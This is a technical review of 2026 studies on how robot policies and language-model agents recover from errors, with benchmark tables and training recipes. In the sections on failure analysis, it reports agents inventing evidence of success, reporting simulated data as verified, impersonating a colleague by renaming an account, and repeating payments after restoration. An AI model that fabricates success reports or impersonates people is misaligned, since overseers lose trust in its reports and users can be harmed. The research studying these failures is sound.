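In EgoRecovery, a person wearing a head camera and two wrist cameras sets up a failure, such as a brush that has missed its tube, films the correction, and moves on to the next failure. Ge and colleagues collected 516.5 usable recoveries per operator hour with this method, 10.5 times as many as they collected by remote control. Both rates include the time for setup, resets and discarded attempts.

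A human hand doesn't move like a gripper, so the robot doesn't copy the hand's actions. The method extracts only four numbers, which roughly describe how much corrective movement remains over a short period but not its direction. A separate part of the network estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and this estimate determines how strongly the four numbers affect the robot's actions. The robot learns the direction and the details of contact from a smaller set of recoveries recorded on the robot itself.

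| Training data per task | Success from normal starts | Success from failed states |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same plus 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| The same robot data plus 300 human recoveries, simply mixed in | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data as the previous row, used with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

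Human recoveries helped little without any robot recoveries. At the measured rates, an operator needs about 35 minutes to collect 300 human recoveries and about an hour to collect 50 robot recoveries. When the researchers used those 35 minutes to collect 30 more robot recoveries instead, success from failed states reached only 60.0%.

Each percentage comes from 80 test runs, 20 on each of the four tasks, with a single training run per model. The 95% confidence intervals for success from failed states are about 76% to 91% for EgoRecovery and 60% to 80% for simple mixing. Because these intervals overlap, the benefit of recovery data is much clearer than any advantage of EgoRecovery over simple mixing.

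The failed states were also fairly mild. In the brush task, the robot began with the brush in one gripper and the tube in the other, so it only had to retry the insertion. This may explain why EgoRecovery's success rate was higher from failed states than from normal starts.

### Recovery programs written by an AI agent

In simulation, software can produce the corrections. Qi and colleagues gave this job to an AI agent that writes and runs code. Each round has four steps:

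1. The current policy attempts the tasks, and the agent examines a sample of the failures. It groups together failures that stall at the same step for the same reason, such as a two-armed robot that can't continue because both its hands are full.
2. For each group, the agent writes a detector, which finds this failure in recordings, and a recovery program, which completes the interrupted step. The program has to succeed on at least 70% of a set of failed states kept back for testing.
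3. The simulator restores the failed states and makes altered copies, for example by moving the robot or an object. The recovery program runs from all of them, and only its successful runs become training data.
4. The policy trains on equal shares of recoveries and original demonstrations. It then works without the agent, and its new failures begin the next round.

| Platform | Tasks | Overall success before training | Overall success after two rounds | Recovery from targeted failures before training | Recovery from targeted failures after one round |
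|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 50 | 79% | 93% | 18% | 54% |
| RoboCasa | 10 | 79% | 91% | 35% | 46% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 6 | 23% | 34% | 28% | 44% |

The recovery rates in the table stop after one round because the agent then revised its detectors, which makes later rates hard to compare. The targeted failures also became rarer, falling on RoboTwin from 29% of runs before training to 16% after one round. The policy therefore learned to avoid these failures as well as to escape from them.

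An experiment on a single task, picking up trash, compared similar amounts of different kinds of additional data. Adding recoveries raised the success rate from 43% to 58%. With ordinary successes added instead, the rate was 35%, even though collecting them took twice as much simulation time and about 16 hours of human work. When a separate agent solved each failure in its own way, the rate dropped to 20%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency, because a robot with a mobile base and two long arms can reach the same object in many ways. Each version was tested only 40 times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 20% suggests that recovery data can hurt if the demonstrations don't follow a consistent strategy.

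Recovery data also goes out of date when the policy is retrained. The first set of programs detected and repaired 67% to 94% of the original policies' failures, depending on the platform, but only 27% to 47% of the retrained policies' failures. After the agent revised the programs, the rate on the retrained policies' failures rose to between 71% and 83%. DAgger collects new data in every round for the same reason.

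These results come entirely from simulation, where the agent can read the exact position of every object and restore a failed state on demand. A team working with a real robot would have to estimate those positions and rebuild each scene by hand.

### Deciding how much to demonstrate

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) also uses an AI agent as the teacher, but here the agent itself steers the simulated robot, using the same camera images as the policy. The method, local recovery supervision, is designed to avoid demonstrations that are too short or too long. After a missed grasp, for example, showing only how to pick up a cup isn't enough if the policy then drops it immediately. But demonstrating the whole remaining task wastes effort on steps the policy can already do.

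The method therefore tests the policy after each correction. The policy takes over for up to 60 actions, and any progress it makes must last for another 10. If the policy fails, the simulator returns to the point where the teacher stopped, and the teacher continues from there. Another model then grades each of the teacher's actions, and only unbroken stretches of good actions become training data.

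In the main experiment, a policy failed in 67 of 300 practice scenes, and the method obtained 27 accepted corrections from these failures. The corrections made up only about 1.5% of the actions in the later training data. The retrained policy succeeded in 88 of 100 test scenes, compared with 78 for a policy that received the same amount of extra training on the original data alone.

The recovery-trained policy solved 18 scenes that the other policy failed, but it failed 8 that the other solved. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7.6% of the time. In an earlier experiment with a smaller policy, 26 corrections raised success from 102 to 112 of 130 scenes. The policy trained on corrections did better in both experiments, but each experiment had only one training run per condition and a single round of corrections.

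All the test runs began from normal starting positions, so they don't show whether the policy recovers better or just makes fewer mistakes. Zhang acknowledges this and proposes further tests that start from a separate set of failed states.

### Returning to a checkpoint without retraining

*Rewind-IL* leaves the policy unchanged and intervenes while the robot is working. It is for policies that use action chunking, whose successive predictions overlap. At every step, a program calculates the mean squared difference between the policy's new plan and its plan from one step earlier. A sudden rise suggests something unexpected has happened. The alarm threshold comes from ten successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure.

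Before the robot starts work, a model that interprets video picks out safe moments in the demonstrations, such as just after a grasp. These become checkpoints, and the program tracks which one the robot passed most recently. When the alarm goes off, the arm moves straight back to its position at that checkpoint, the program discards the old plan, and the policy tries again.

On six real tasks with a two-armed robot, with 20 runs per task and condition, this raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0%. In a harder test, an operator interfered with every run until a step failed, for instance by pushing an object or reopening a drawer. Success was then 18.3% without the method and 76.7% with it.

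Success depended more on where the robot returned to than on how the program detected the failure. With a different detector, success under interference was still 67.5%. But when the robot backed up only until the warning signal cleared, success was 20.8%, because it stopped on the same path that had led to the failure. Chen and colleagues also observed that restarting from a failed state usually reproduces the failure. The result also supports RaC's rule of first going back to a familiar state.

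Rewinding moves the arm but not the objects. If the cup has fallen over, the policy must still be able to stand it up. The arm also needs a clear path back, and the policy must already be able to do the task from a good starting point. The simulated tests excluded tasks that the policy could barely do, such as serving a coffee mug, where it succeeded only 6% of the time.

The detector missed half of the failures in towel folding, where plans vary even when the task is going well. It might also miss a failure in which the policy steadily carries an empty gripper to the shelf, because the policy's successive plans agree.

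### Failures missing from the training data

There is little evidence that recovery skills transfer to new kinds of failure. Ge and colleagues changed the positions of objects between training and testing but kept the same kinds of failure, and they say their results don't extend to qualitatively new recovery skills. The operator's interference in the *Rewind-IL* tests was new to the policy, but the policy could recover by repeating a step it had already learned.

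Qi and colleagues also counted runs that failed for reasons other than the targeted failures, which allows a rough check of whether recovery skills transfer. After one round of training, with the same detectors, the share of such runs rose from 2.1% to 4.0% on RoboTwin and from 14.2% to 16.7% on BEHAVIOR-1K, but fell from 2.8% to 1.4% on RoboCasa. If recovery skills transferred widely, we would expect the share to fall on all three platforms.

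However, a policy that no longer gets stuck early in a task reaches later steps, where it can fail in other ways. In a meat-canning task, the policy got better at taking a jar out of a cabinet and then began to fail at later steps, such as opening the jar. A better test would leave one whole type of failure, such as toppled objects, out of the training data and measure how often the policy recovered from it.

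The data will usually also lack rare external faults, such as the gripper motor failure in the earlier example, because retraining methods rely on failures that occurred during the policy's own runs or that people thought to stage.

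## How well language-model agents recover: the measurements

A language-model agent can carry on without noticing a mistake, like a robot that carries an empty gripper to the shelf. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked, wrote the whole site in the wrong folder, and saw the first error message 21 steps later, when it tried to save its work to the repository. In 2026, several groups measured how often agents recover from such states. Their figures range from about 1% to 85%, mainly because they tested different failures and defined recovery differently.

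### Files, tools and the agent's own history

For a language-model agent, the state includes the files, windows, web pages and accounts that it can change. The agent's own errors, such as editing the wrong file or typing a city into the browser's address bar instead of a booking form, make the state off-nominal. Other faults come from outside the agent, such as a search tool that returns only error messages or a weather tool that reports on the wrong city.

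The agent's history is also part of the state, because the model's input usually includes its earlier actions and their results. Its mistakes therefore stay in its input, whereas a robot policy that receives only the latest camera image has no record of how it missed a grasp. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its input contains its own earlier ones. This is a form of compounding error, since one mistake changes the input to every later step.

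In the test behind this finding, the model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models also showed self-conditioning, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned in writing before each answer. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped it continue correctly for longer. That works for a running total, but an agent that can't see its early steps may lose track of which file it changed. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

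### Going back to an earlier state

In October 2026, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, introduced ReTrace, a test of whether computer-use agents can undo an error. These agents work through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Many programs offer no reliable way to reset everything to an earlier moment, so the agent has to find its own way back. ReTrace creates and scores each test case in four steps:

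1. The agent completes a task on an Ubuntu or Windows desktop. A program replays the same actions three times and keeps the run only if the task succeeds every time.
2. The program replays the run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target state. The same model, now with instructions to go off course, takes one or more wrong actions. The case is kept only if the task's automatic checker then reports a failure.
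3. The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover.
4. The program replays the rest of the original successful run. Recovery counts only if those actions now complete the task and the screen had returned to almost exactly its earlier appearance.

The replay in the last step catches damage that a screenshot can't show, such as a changed settings file. In the short tests, the model took one wrong action. GPT-5.4 took two, because its first was usually just a screenshot. In the longer tests, the target state was five steps back.

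Bang and colleagues first let each agent continue under its ordinary instructions, without telling it that anything was wrong. The table gives the share of Ubuntu test cases in which each agent restored the target state, averaged over three samples of cases.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
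| GPT-5.4 (computer-use version) | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In their main experiments, EvoCUA-32B averaged under 1%.

For the three strongest models in the table, the rate falls as the agent gets more steps. Extra steps should not make an agent worse at repairing a mistake, so the agents probably kept working on the task. An agent that fixed its mistake within two steps and then moved on would no longer be in the target state after ten, so it would fail the test. The low rates therefore show that agents rarely stop at the earlier state, but agents may still fix their errors often.

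The agents recovered much more often when given explicit instructions to go back and a screenshot of the target state. Bang and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.86%, which must mean percentage points, because they also describe the overall gain as more than tenfold. A relative increase of 17.86% would raise a 10% recovery rate only to about 12%. They conclude that the agents can recover but that ordinary instructions don't bring this ability out. However, the explicit instructions and screenshot also made the task easier, because the agent didn't have to work out that it needed to recover or where to return.

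ReTrace's scoring is reasonable but not clearly better than simpler alternatives. In 50 cases where ReTrace and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether an agent had recovered, human annotators sided with ReTrace 54% of the time, which is close to chance. They sided with it more often over verdicts based on the screen alone (63%) or the replayed actions alone (82%).

### Does training on successes weaken recovery?

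Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen gained the most from explicit instructions. EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which had extensive further training on computer tasks, gained less. Bang and colleagues suggest that this training weakened their ability to recover because it used runs that only moved forward towards success. The idea fits the shortage of recovery examples in robot data, and could also explain why EvoCUA completed more of the Ubuntu tasks without help than Qwen did (about 55% compared with 39%) but was much worse at restoring earlier states.

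But the evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in size, original training and developer. Each model faced errors created from its own successful runs, so the test cases differed too.

The two specialized models also differed greatly from each other. In one set of short tests with explicit instructions, UI-TARS restored the state in 27% to 32% of cases, depending on its settings, while EvoCUA did so in 0% to 4%. On Windows, EvoCUA's rate was 14% to 20%. Training on successes may contribute to poor recovery, but it can't explain these differences by itself. Testing the same model before and after such training would be much more informative.

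### Restoring a state to finish the task

Returning to an earlier state helps only if the agent then does better. Bang and colleagues took 83 failed runs of EvoCUA, had another model mark the step where each went wrong, and rebuilt earlier states by replaying the recorded actions. Resuming partway through a run succeeded more often than restarting the task. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two attempts, and it shrank as the number rose to five.

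In practice, the agent has to restore the state itself. In the full system, a separate model checks every step for errors and chooses which earlier state to return to. The agent's own model then receives recovery instructions and has up to ten steps to reach that state. The table gives the share of Ubuntu tasks completed, with the variation over two runs.

| Model | Without recovery attempts | With recovery attempts |
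|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 |

Recovery attempts appeared to help the models that were better at restoring states and to harm the other two. But the ranges being compared all overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. The clearest gain came when Qwen also received its full history up to the target state, which raised its success rate from 39.38% to 44.26% over three runs. This was the best of four variants, so it may overstate the benefit.

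An imperfect recovery can plausibly make things worse. In one case, an agent had to align text to the right. The recovery left the mouse pointer over the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the screen after the recovery, but the agent acted as though the font menu were still open.

### Fixing an error by any route

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that agents made during ordinary work. Its October 2026 dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 errors. The agents resolved 725 of these (51.7%) without outside help. An error counted as resolved once the recording showed that it no longer obstructed the task, whether the agent had gone back or found another way forward.

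In one run, an agent booking a flight typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

| Model | Tasks | Errors resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |

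The difference between the two Claude models remained about 20 percentage points on tasks where all three desktop agents had made errors, so it doesn't come only from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's lower rate is harder to interpret because GPT-5 worked on different tasks with different software, and its recordings lacked screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries.

Agents usually recovered quickly, with a median of two steps from error to resolution on the desktop and three on the web, although the longest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent resolved the error without showing any sign that it had noticed it. For example, an agent might switch repeatedly between two product pages without learning anything new and then choose the right product.

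After resolving one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. But some types of error are easier to fix, so an agent that has fixed one misplaced click will probably fix another, even if it learned nothing from the first.

Resolving errors also doesn't guarantee success. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every recorded error, 20.6% when they resolved none, and 18.0% when they resolved only some. Every run in the last group had at least two errors, so those tasks may have been harder. The comparison therefore can't show that partial recovery is useless.

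### Two meanings of recovery

ReTrace and ReInBench, which seem to disagree about whether agents can recover, measure different behavior. Suppose an agent types a total into the wrong cell of a spreadsheet, then deletes it, types it into the correct cell and continues. ReInBench would count the error as resolved. ReTrace would probably count a failure, because the screen no longer looks as it did before the mistake. The results are compatible if agents usually correct errors from the current state instead of restoring the earlier one.

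ReTrace also used deliberate errors and allowed at most ten steps, while ReInBench used natural errors and followed each run to its end. The desktop agents in ReInBench were different models from those in ReTrace. ReInBench's figures are the better guide to how often agents overcome everyday mistakes. ReTrace is more relevant when a mistake has side effects. For example, an agent tidying a folder might finish the job after overwriting a file the user wanted to keep, and only restoring the file would repair the damage.

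In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether the agent finishes the whole task, a stricter test than whether it resolves one error. They collected failed runs from 12 agents, replayed each run to a point just after the decisive mistake, and gave the agent under test the resulting state and the history that led to it.

Success rates fell as more steps passed after the mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake, but 33.5% when it took over five steps after. By then, the environment had moved further from the goal and the history contained more misleading steps. Mistakes in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

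Recovery took more than noticing the mistake. GPT-5.1 acknowledged it immediately in about 34% of cases, both alone and with a separate model that located items on the screen. One step after the mistake, it completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with that help. A low recovery rate can therefore reflect poor mouse control as well as poor judgment about what went wrong.

### Predicting whether an agent needs help

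If agents fix half of their errors within a few steps, intervening after every error would waste effort and might interrupt a recovery already under way. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which uses the goal and up to five steps of history ending at the error to predict whether the agent will resolve it. ReCoF combines a component that learns from past errors and their outcomes, using text and screenshots, with a language model's estimate of how hard the error will be to fix.

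ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents would leave unresolved, depending on the model. When it predicted that an agent would need help, it was right about 70% of the time. Its overall score, which gives equal weight to resolved and unresolved errors, was 73 to 74 out of 100. Simply asking a language model for a prediction scored 62 to 73. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF scored 1.3 points higher than this, which is less than its scores varied between repeated runs.

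These results support using the agent's recent history to decide when to help, but the predictor had the error's location, which a working system would lack. Duan and colleagues also didn't test whether acting on its predictions increases the number of tasks completed.

### When a tool fails

These tests cover errors that agents make themselves, so they show little about how agents recover from outside faults such as failed tools. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolMaze, which inserts faults into 400 tasks that use simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel and converting currencies.

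Some faults are explicit, such as a message that the service is unavailable. Others are silent, meaning the tool returns data in the right format but with an obvious mistake, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number. Either kind can be temporary or permanent. Retrying is enough for a temporary fault, but a permanent one requires another tool. If none exists, the agent should stop and report the problem.

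The recovery rate is the share of runs reaching the fault in which the agent responded in one of these ways. The recovery cost measures wasted work. It is 50% if the agent used eight more tool calls when four would have been enough, and 100% if the agent failed the task. The table gives average results with ordinary instructions.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recovery rate / cost | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: recovery rate / cost | Qwen3.5-397B: recovery rate / cost |
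|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | 59.7% / 49.0% | 84.7% / 30.0% | 78.0% / 31.6% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.7% / 71.6% | 37.7% / 63.6% | 28.4% / 57.7% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.1% / 90.9% | 12.4% / 85.2% | 7.1% / 67.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 7.1% / 91.8% | 12.0% / 87.6% | 4.8% / 68.9% |

The recovery cost can be misleading because a run that goes wrong before it reaches the fault counts as zero cost, which favors models that often fail early. Qwen recovered from fewer silent permanent faults than Claude, yet its recovery cost was lower. With no fault present, Qwen completed only 42% of the tasks, compared with 77% for Claude.

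Agents often failed to recover because they did not question what the tool had returned. Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests with instructions that warned of tool failures and told the agent to check whether results made sense. On tasks with silent temporary faults, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. Across all four kinds of fault, its average success rate rose from 26.4% to 46.3%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 31.2% to 43.6%. Both models completed about 70% of tasks when the tools had no faults, so the warning closed only part of the gap.

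Agents also often failed to stop when they should have. In tasks with no alternative tool, the only correct response to an explicit permanent error was to stop, which counted as recovery. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped in 13.8% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 14.3% and Gemini in 17.2%. Those instructions told agents to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, which may partly explain the low rates.

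Larger models were only modestly better at recovering. Among six open-weight models, the success rate without faults rose by about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while the recovery rate rose by about 5 points. The models came from four developers, so differences in training may account for some of this pattern.

*ParaRecover* (September 2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools at once, also distinguishes eventual success from efficient recovery. After an error, more than 89% of the agents' plans could still complete the task in later rounds. But the agents were better at locating the error than at changing the plan precisely, and they made many unnecessary tool calls.

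GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are among the newest models in these recovery tests. ReInBench used the later GPT-6.1-sol only to help annotate the recordings. The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that later models can recover substantially better, so these figures may understate what current agents can do.

### Where errors enter and when they show

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an analysis of 1,794 coding runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the error that eventually caused the failure. The median run made this error at step 7 and showed the first visible sign of it around step 16. By about step 12, it had passed the point after which the annotators saw no successful correction, although correction may still have been possible.

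Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible warning signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with warnings, 92% of the successful ones responded to at least one in time, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Limiting the length of repair attempts might therefore save time, though it would also cut off some slow recoveries.

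Once a failed run had passed the point of no observed return, only 18% of agents gave up quickly. Another 24% spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Others repeated the same approach or ran checks that couldn't change the result. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, usually after the run was beyond repair. An agent's own report is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has recovered.

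Zhao and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read unfinished runs and detect those that had passed this point. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8% of such runs. This is a serious obstacle for predictors like ReCoF, which need an error to be identified before they can decide whether to help.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (November 2026) looked more closely at why warnings go unused, using 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In the largest group of runs, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. The failure typically became visible about two thirds of a run later.

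In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68. In 41, they had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For instance, one agent noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the places as verified.

The agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the underlying error, often because the new plan kept the same mistaken belief. The study included only failed runs, which excluded any run where an agent fully corrected its error and finished the task, so this result can't be compared directly with ReInBench's more favorable findings.

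A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked the full records. For 88 of the runs, an earlier dataset included human labels for the step that decided the failure. The model placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 59% of these runs, and when the two differed, the model's choice was usually earlier. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

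A text search that did not depend on the annotations showed that in 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and ended the agents' work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Labels in the original dataset attributed 21 of those failures to an agent other than the coordinating one. Anyone using such labels to study recovery could mistake an outside fault for an agent's error.

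### Restored agents and committed actions

Many agent systems save checkpoints to return to after a failure. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so restored agents would probably have repeated it. These judgments come from reading the records; nobody restored the agents and ran them again.

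Returning to a checkpoint can also create new errors, because it resets the agent's memory without undoing its actions in the outside world. If an agent pays an invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of paying and may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that restored agents can repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. They could not measure the problem because none of the runs they analyzed had lasting effects on outside systems.

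Ordinary software often prevents duplicate payments by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, so the receiving system can ignore repeats. When a language model retries a payment, it writes the request from scratch, and the new version may differ enough that an identifier based on the original no longer matches.

Some actions have effects that need a separate repair even if the agent never repeats the action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would end the waiting, but its account would still have the wrong name.

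## Teaching language-model agents to recover from their own mistakes

Developers often train a small language-model agent on a larger model's successful transcripts. This is behavior cloning, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. Like a cloned robot policy, the student sees few examples of recovery. If the teacher opens the right file immediately, for example, its transcript doesn't show what to do after spending twenty turns in the wrong one.

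Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far student models drift from their teacher. Their two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, had learned to fix software bugs from transcripts of the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran students and teacher on ten bugs, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. Some of the distance may reflect a different working style rather than mistakes, but either way the student ends up with histories that its training data didn't contain.

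### Where the analogy with robots is weaker

A language model's actions are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), so a student can reproduce its teacher's action exactly. The exponential error growth proved for smooth robot controllers therefore doesn't directly apply. The more favorable results of Foster and colleagues are more applicable, although a small student may be unable to represent its teacher's policy. Pretraining text also contains many corrections, such as forum replies that point out a bug, and a model can reason in writing about an error before it acts.

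Language models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they can correct in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own answer, then let 14 open models continue. The blind spot, defined as the relative loss in accuracy when the error is in the model's own answer, averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was in the user's message would do so in only about 28% when it was in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

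Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. In five widely used datasets of ordinary answers, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In OpenThoughts3, a dataset of written-out reasoning, the median example contained 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

The results were much worse for errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognize many of the others, in which case a reminder to check won't help.

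### Four training recipes

The main ways to train an agent differ in whose states they use and whose actions serve as labels. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, put them all in one formula. Leaving out optional penalties, each round of training tries to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p,\;a\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}\big[w(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here s is the agent's history so far and a is everything it writes in one turn, including any tool call. The recipe determines the source of states p, the source of actions q and the weight w.

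| Recipe | Whose states | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | Teacher's | Teacher's | Always 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | Positive if the teacher finds the action likelier than the student does, otherwise negative |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Student's | Student's | How much better the run scored than comparable runs |
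| DAgger | A mixture of both | Teacher's | Always 1 |

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program scores the finished work, for example by running tests, so a run of dozens of turns gets only one score. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, weighted by the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus that of the student's. If the student chooses a token with probability 50% and the teacher would choose it with probability 1%, the weight is about −3.9, and training makes that token less likely.

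Distillation's weights can only strengthen or weaken actions that the student tries. Suppose an agent's command to enter a folder has failed and the agent is about to write files in the wrong place. Distillation can penalize writing the files, but DAgger also shows the agent what the teacher would do instead, such as check the current folder first. Distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, while DAgger can use the teacher's text alone.

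### When the teacher becomes unreliable

A teacher can usually correct a single error easily. In an example from *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), a student omits a required argument and receives an error message, which the teacher can use to show the corrected call. But according to the survey, the teacher's feedback can become less reliable as errors accumulate.

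Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher model assigned lower probability to the student model's words with each turn, and that longer training barely helped. They conclude that the teacher performs poorly in late turns. Another possibility is that the teacher correctly assigns low probability to the student's late actions because those actions are poor.

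Guided-OPD lets the teacher take some whole turns. The teacher's share of turns falls from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training. Across three simulated environments and three student sizes, success rates were on average 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary on-policy distillation.

*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces STI-OPD, a training method in which the teacher can replace the student's action at any turn. After the student proposes an action, a program estimates the discrepancy d between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The probability that the teacher replaces the action is d/(1+d), which is 9% for d = 0.1 and 75% for d = 3. STI-OPD beat earlier forms of distillation on every benchmark in the study.

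But when the teacher replaces a student's proposal, that proposal never runs, so the student never faces the state it would have caused. Like taking over from a robot just before it makes a mistake, this teaches avoidance more than recovery. Guided-OPD stops the replacements for the last fifth of training, when the student has to continue from the states its own errors cause.

### DAgger for coding agents

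In *Revisiting DAgger*, Li and colleagues trained students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They tested two ways of mixing student and teacher:

- **Turn by turn.** At each turn, chance decides whether the environment executes the student's action or the teacher's. The teacher's share is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three.
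- **Teacher finishes.** The student works alone for a randomly chosen number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher completes the task.

In both versions, as in the original DAgger, the teacher labels every turn, including those in which the student acted.

The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The researchers used 466 of its 500 tasks because the rest would not run in their setup.

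| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Successful transcripts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points at one size and 3.6 at the other. The 3.9-point lead is about 18 tasks, which could be due to chance, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. The reinforcement learning result is less informative because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338.

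Li and colleagues also measured disagreement between student and teacher in states the student had reached by itself. For the 4B student trained on transcripts, disagreement fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with more training. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would produce this pattern.

The evidence on recovery itself is limited. A language model sorted the failed runs by cause. Among submitted patches that didn't solve the task, syntax and runtime errors were less common after DAgger (15.9%) than after training on transcripts (20.3%). Repetitive loops accounted for 22.7% of the runs without a patch after DAgger and 44.3% after distillation, but only about ten runs per model ended without a patch. None of the tests started from a failure state, so DAgger may have taught the agent to make fewer mistakes rather than to repair them.

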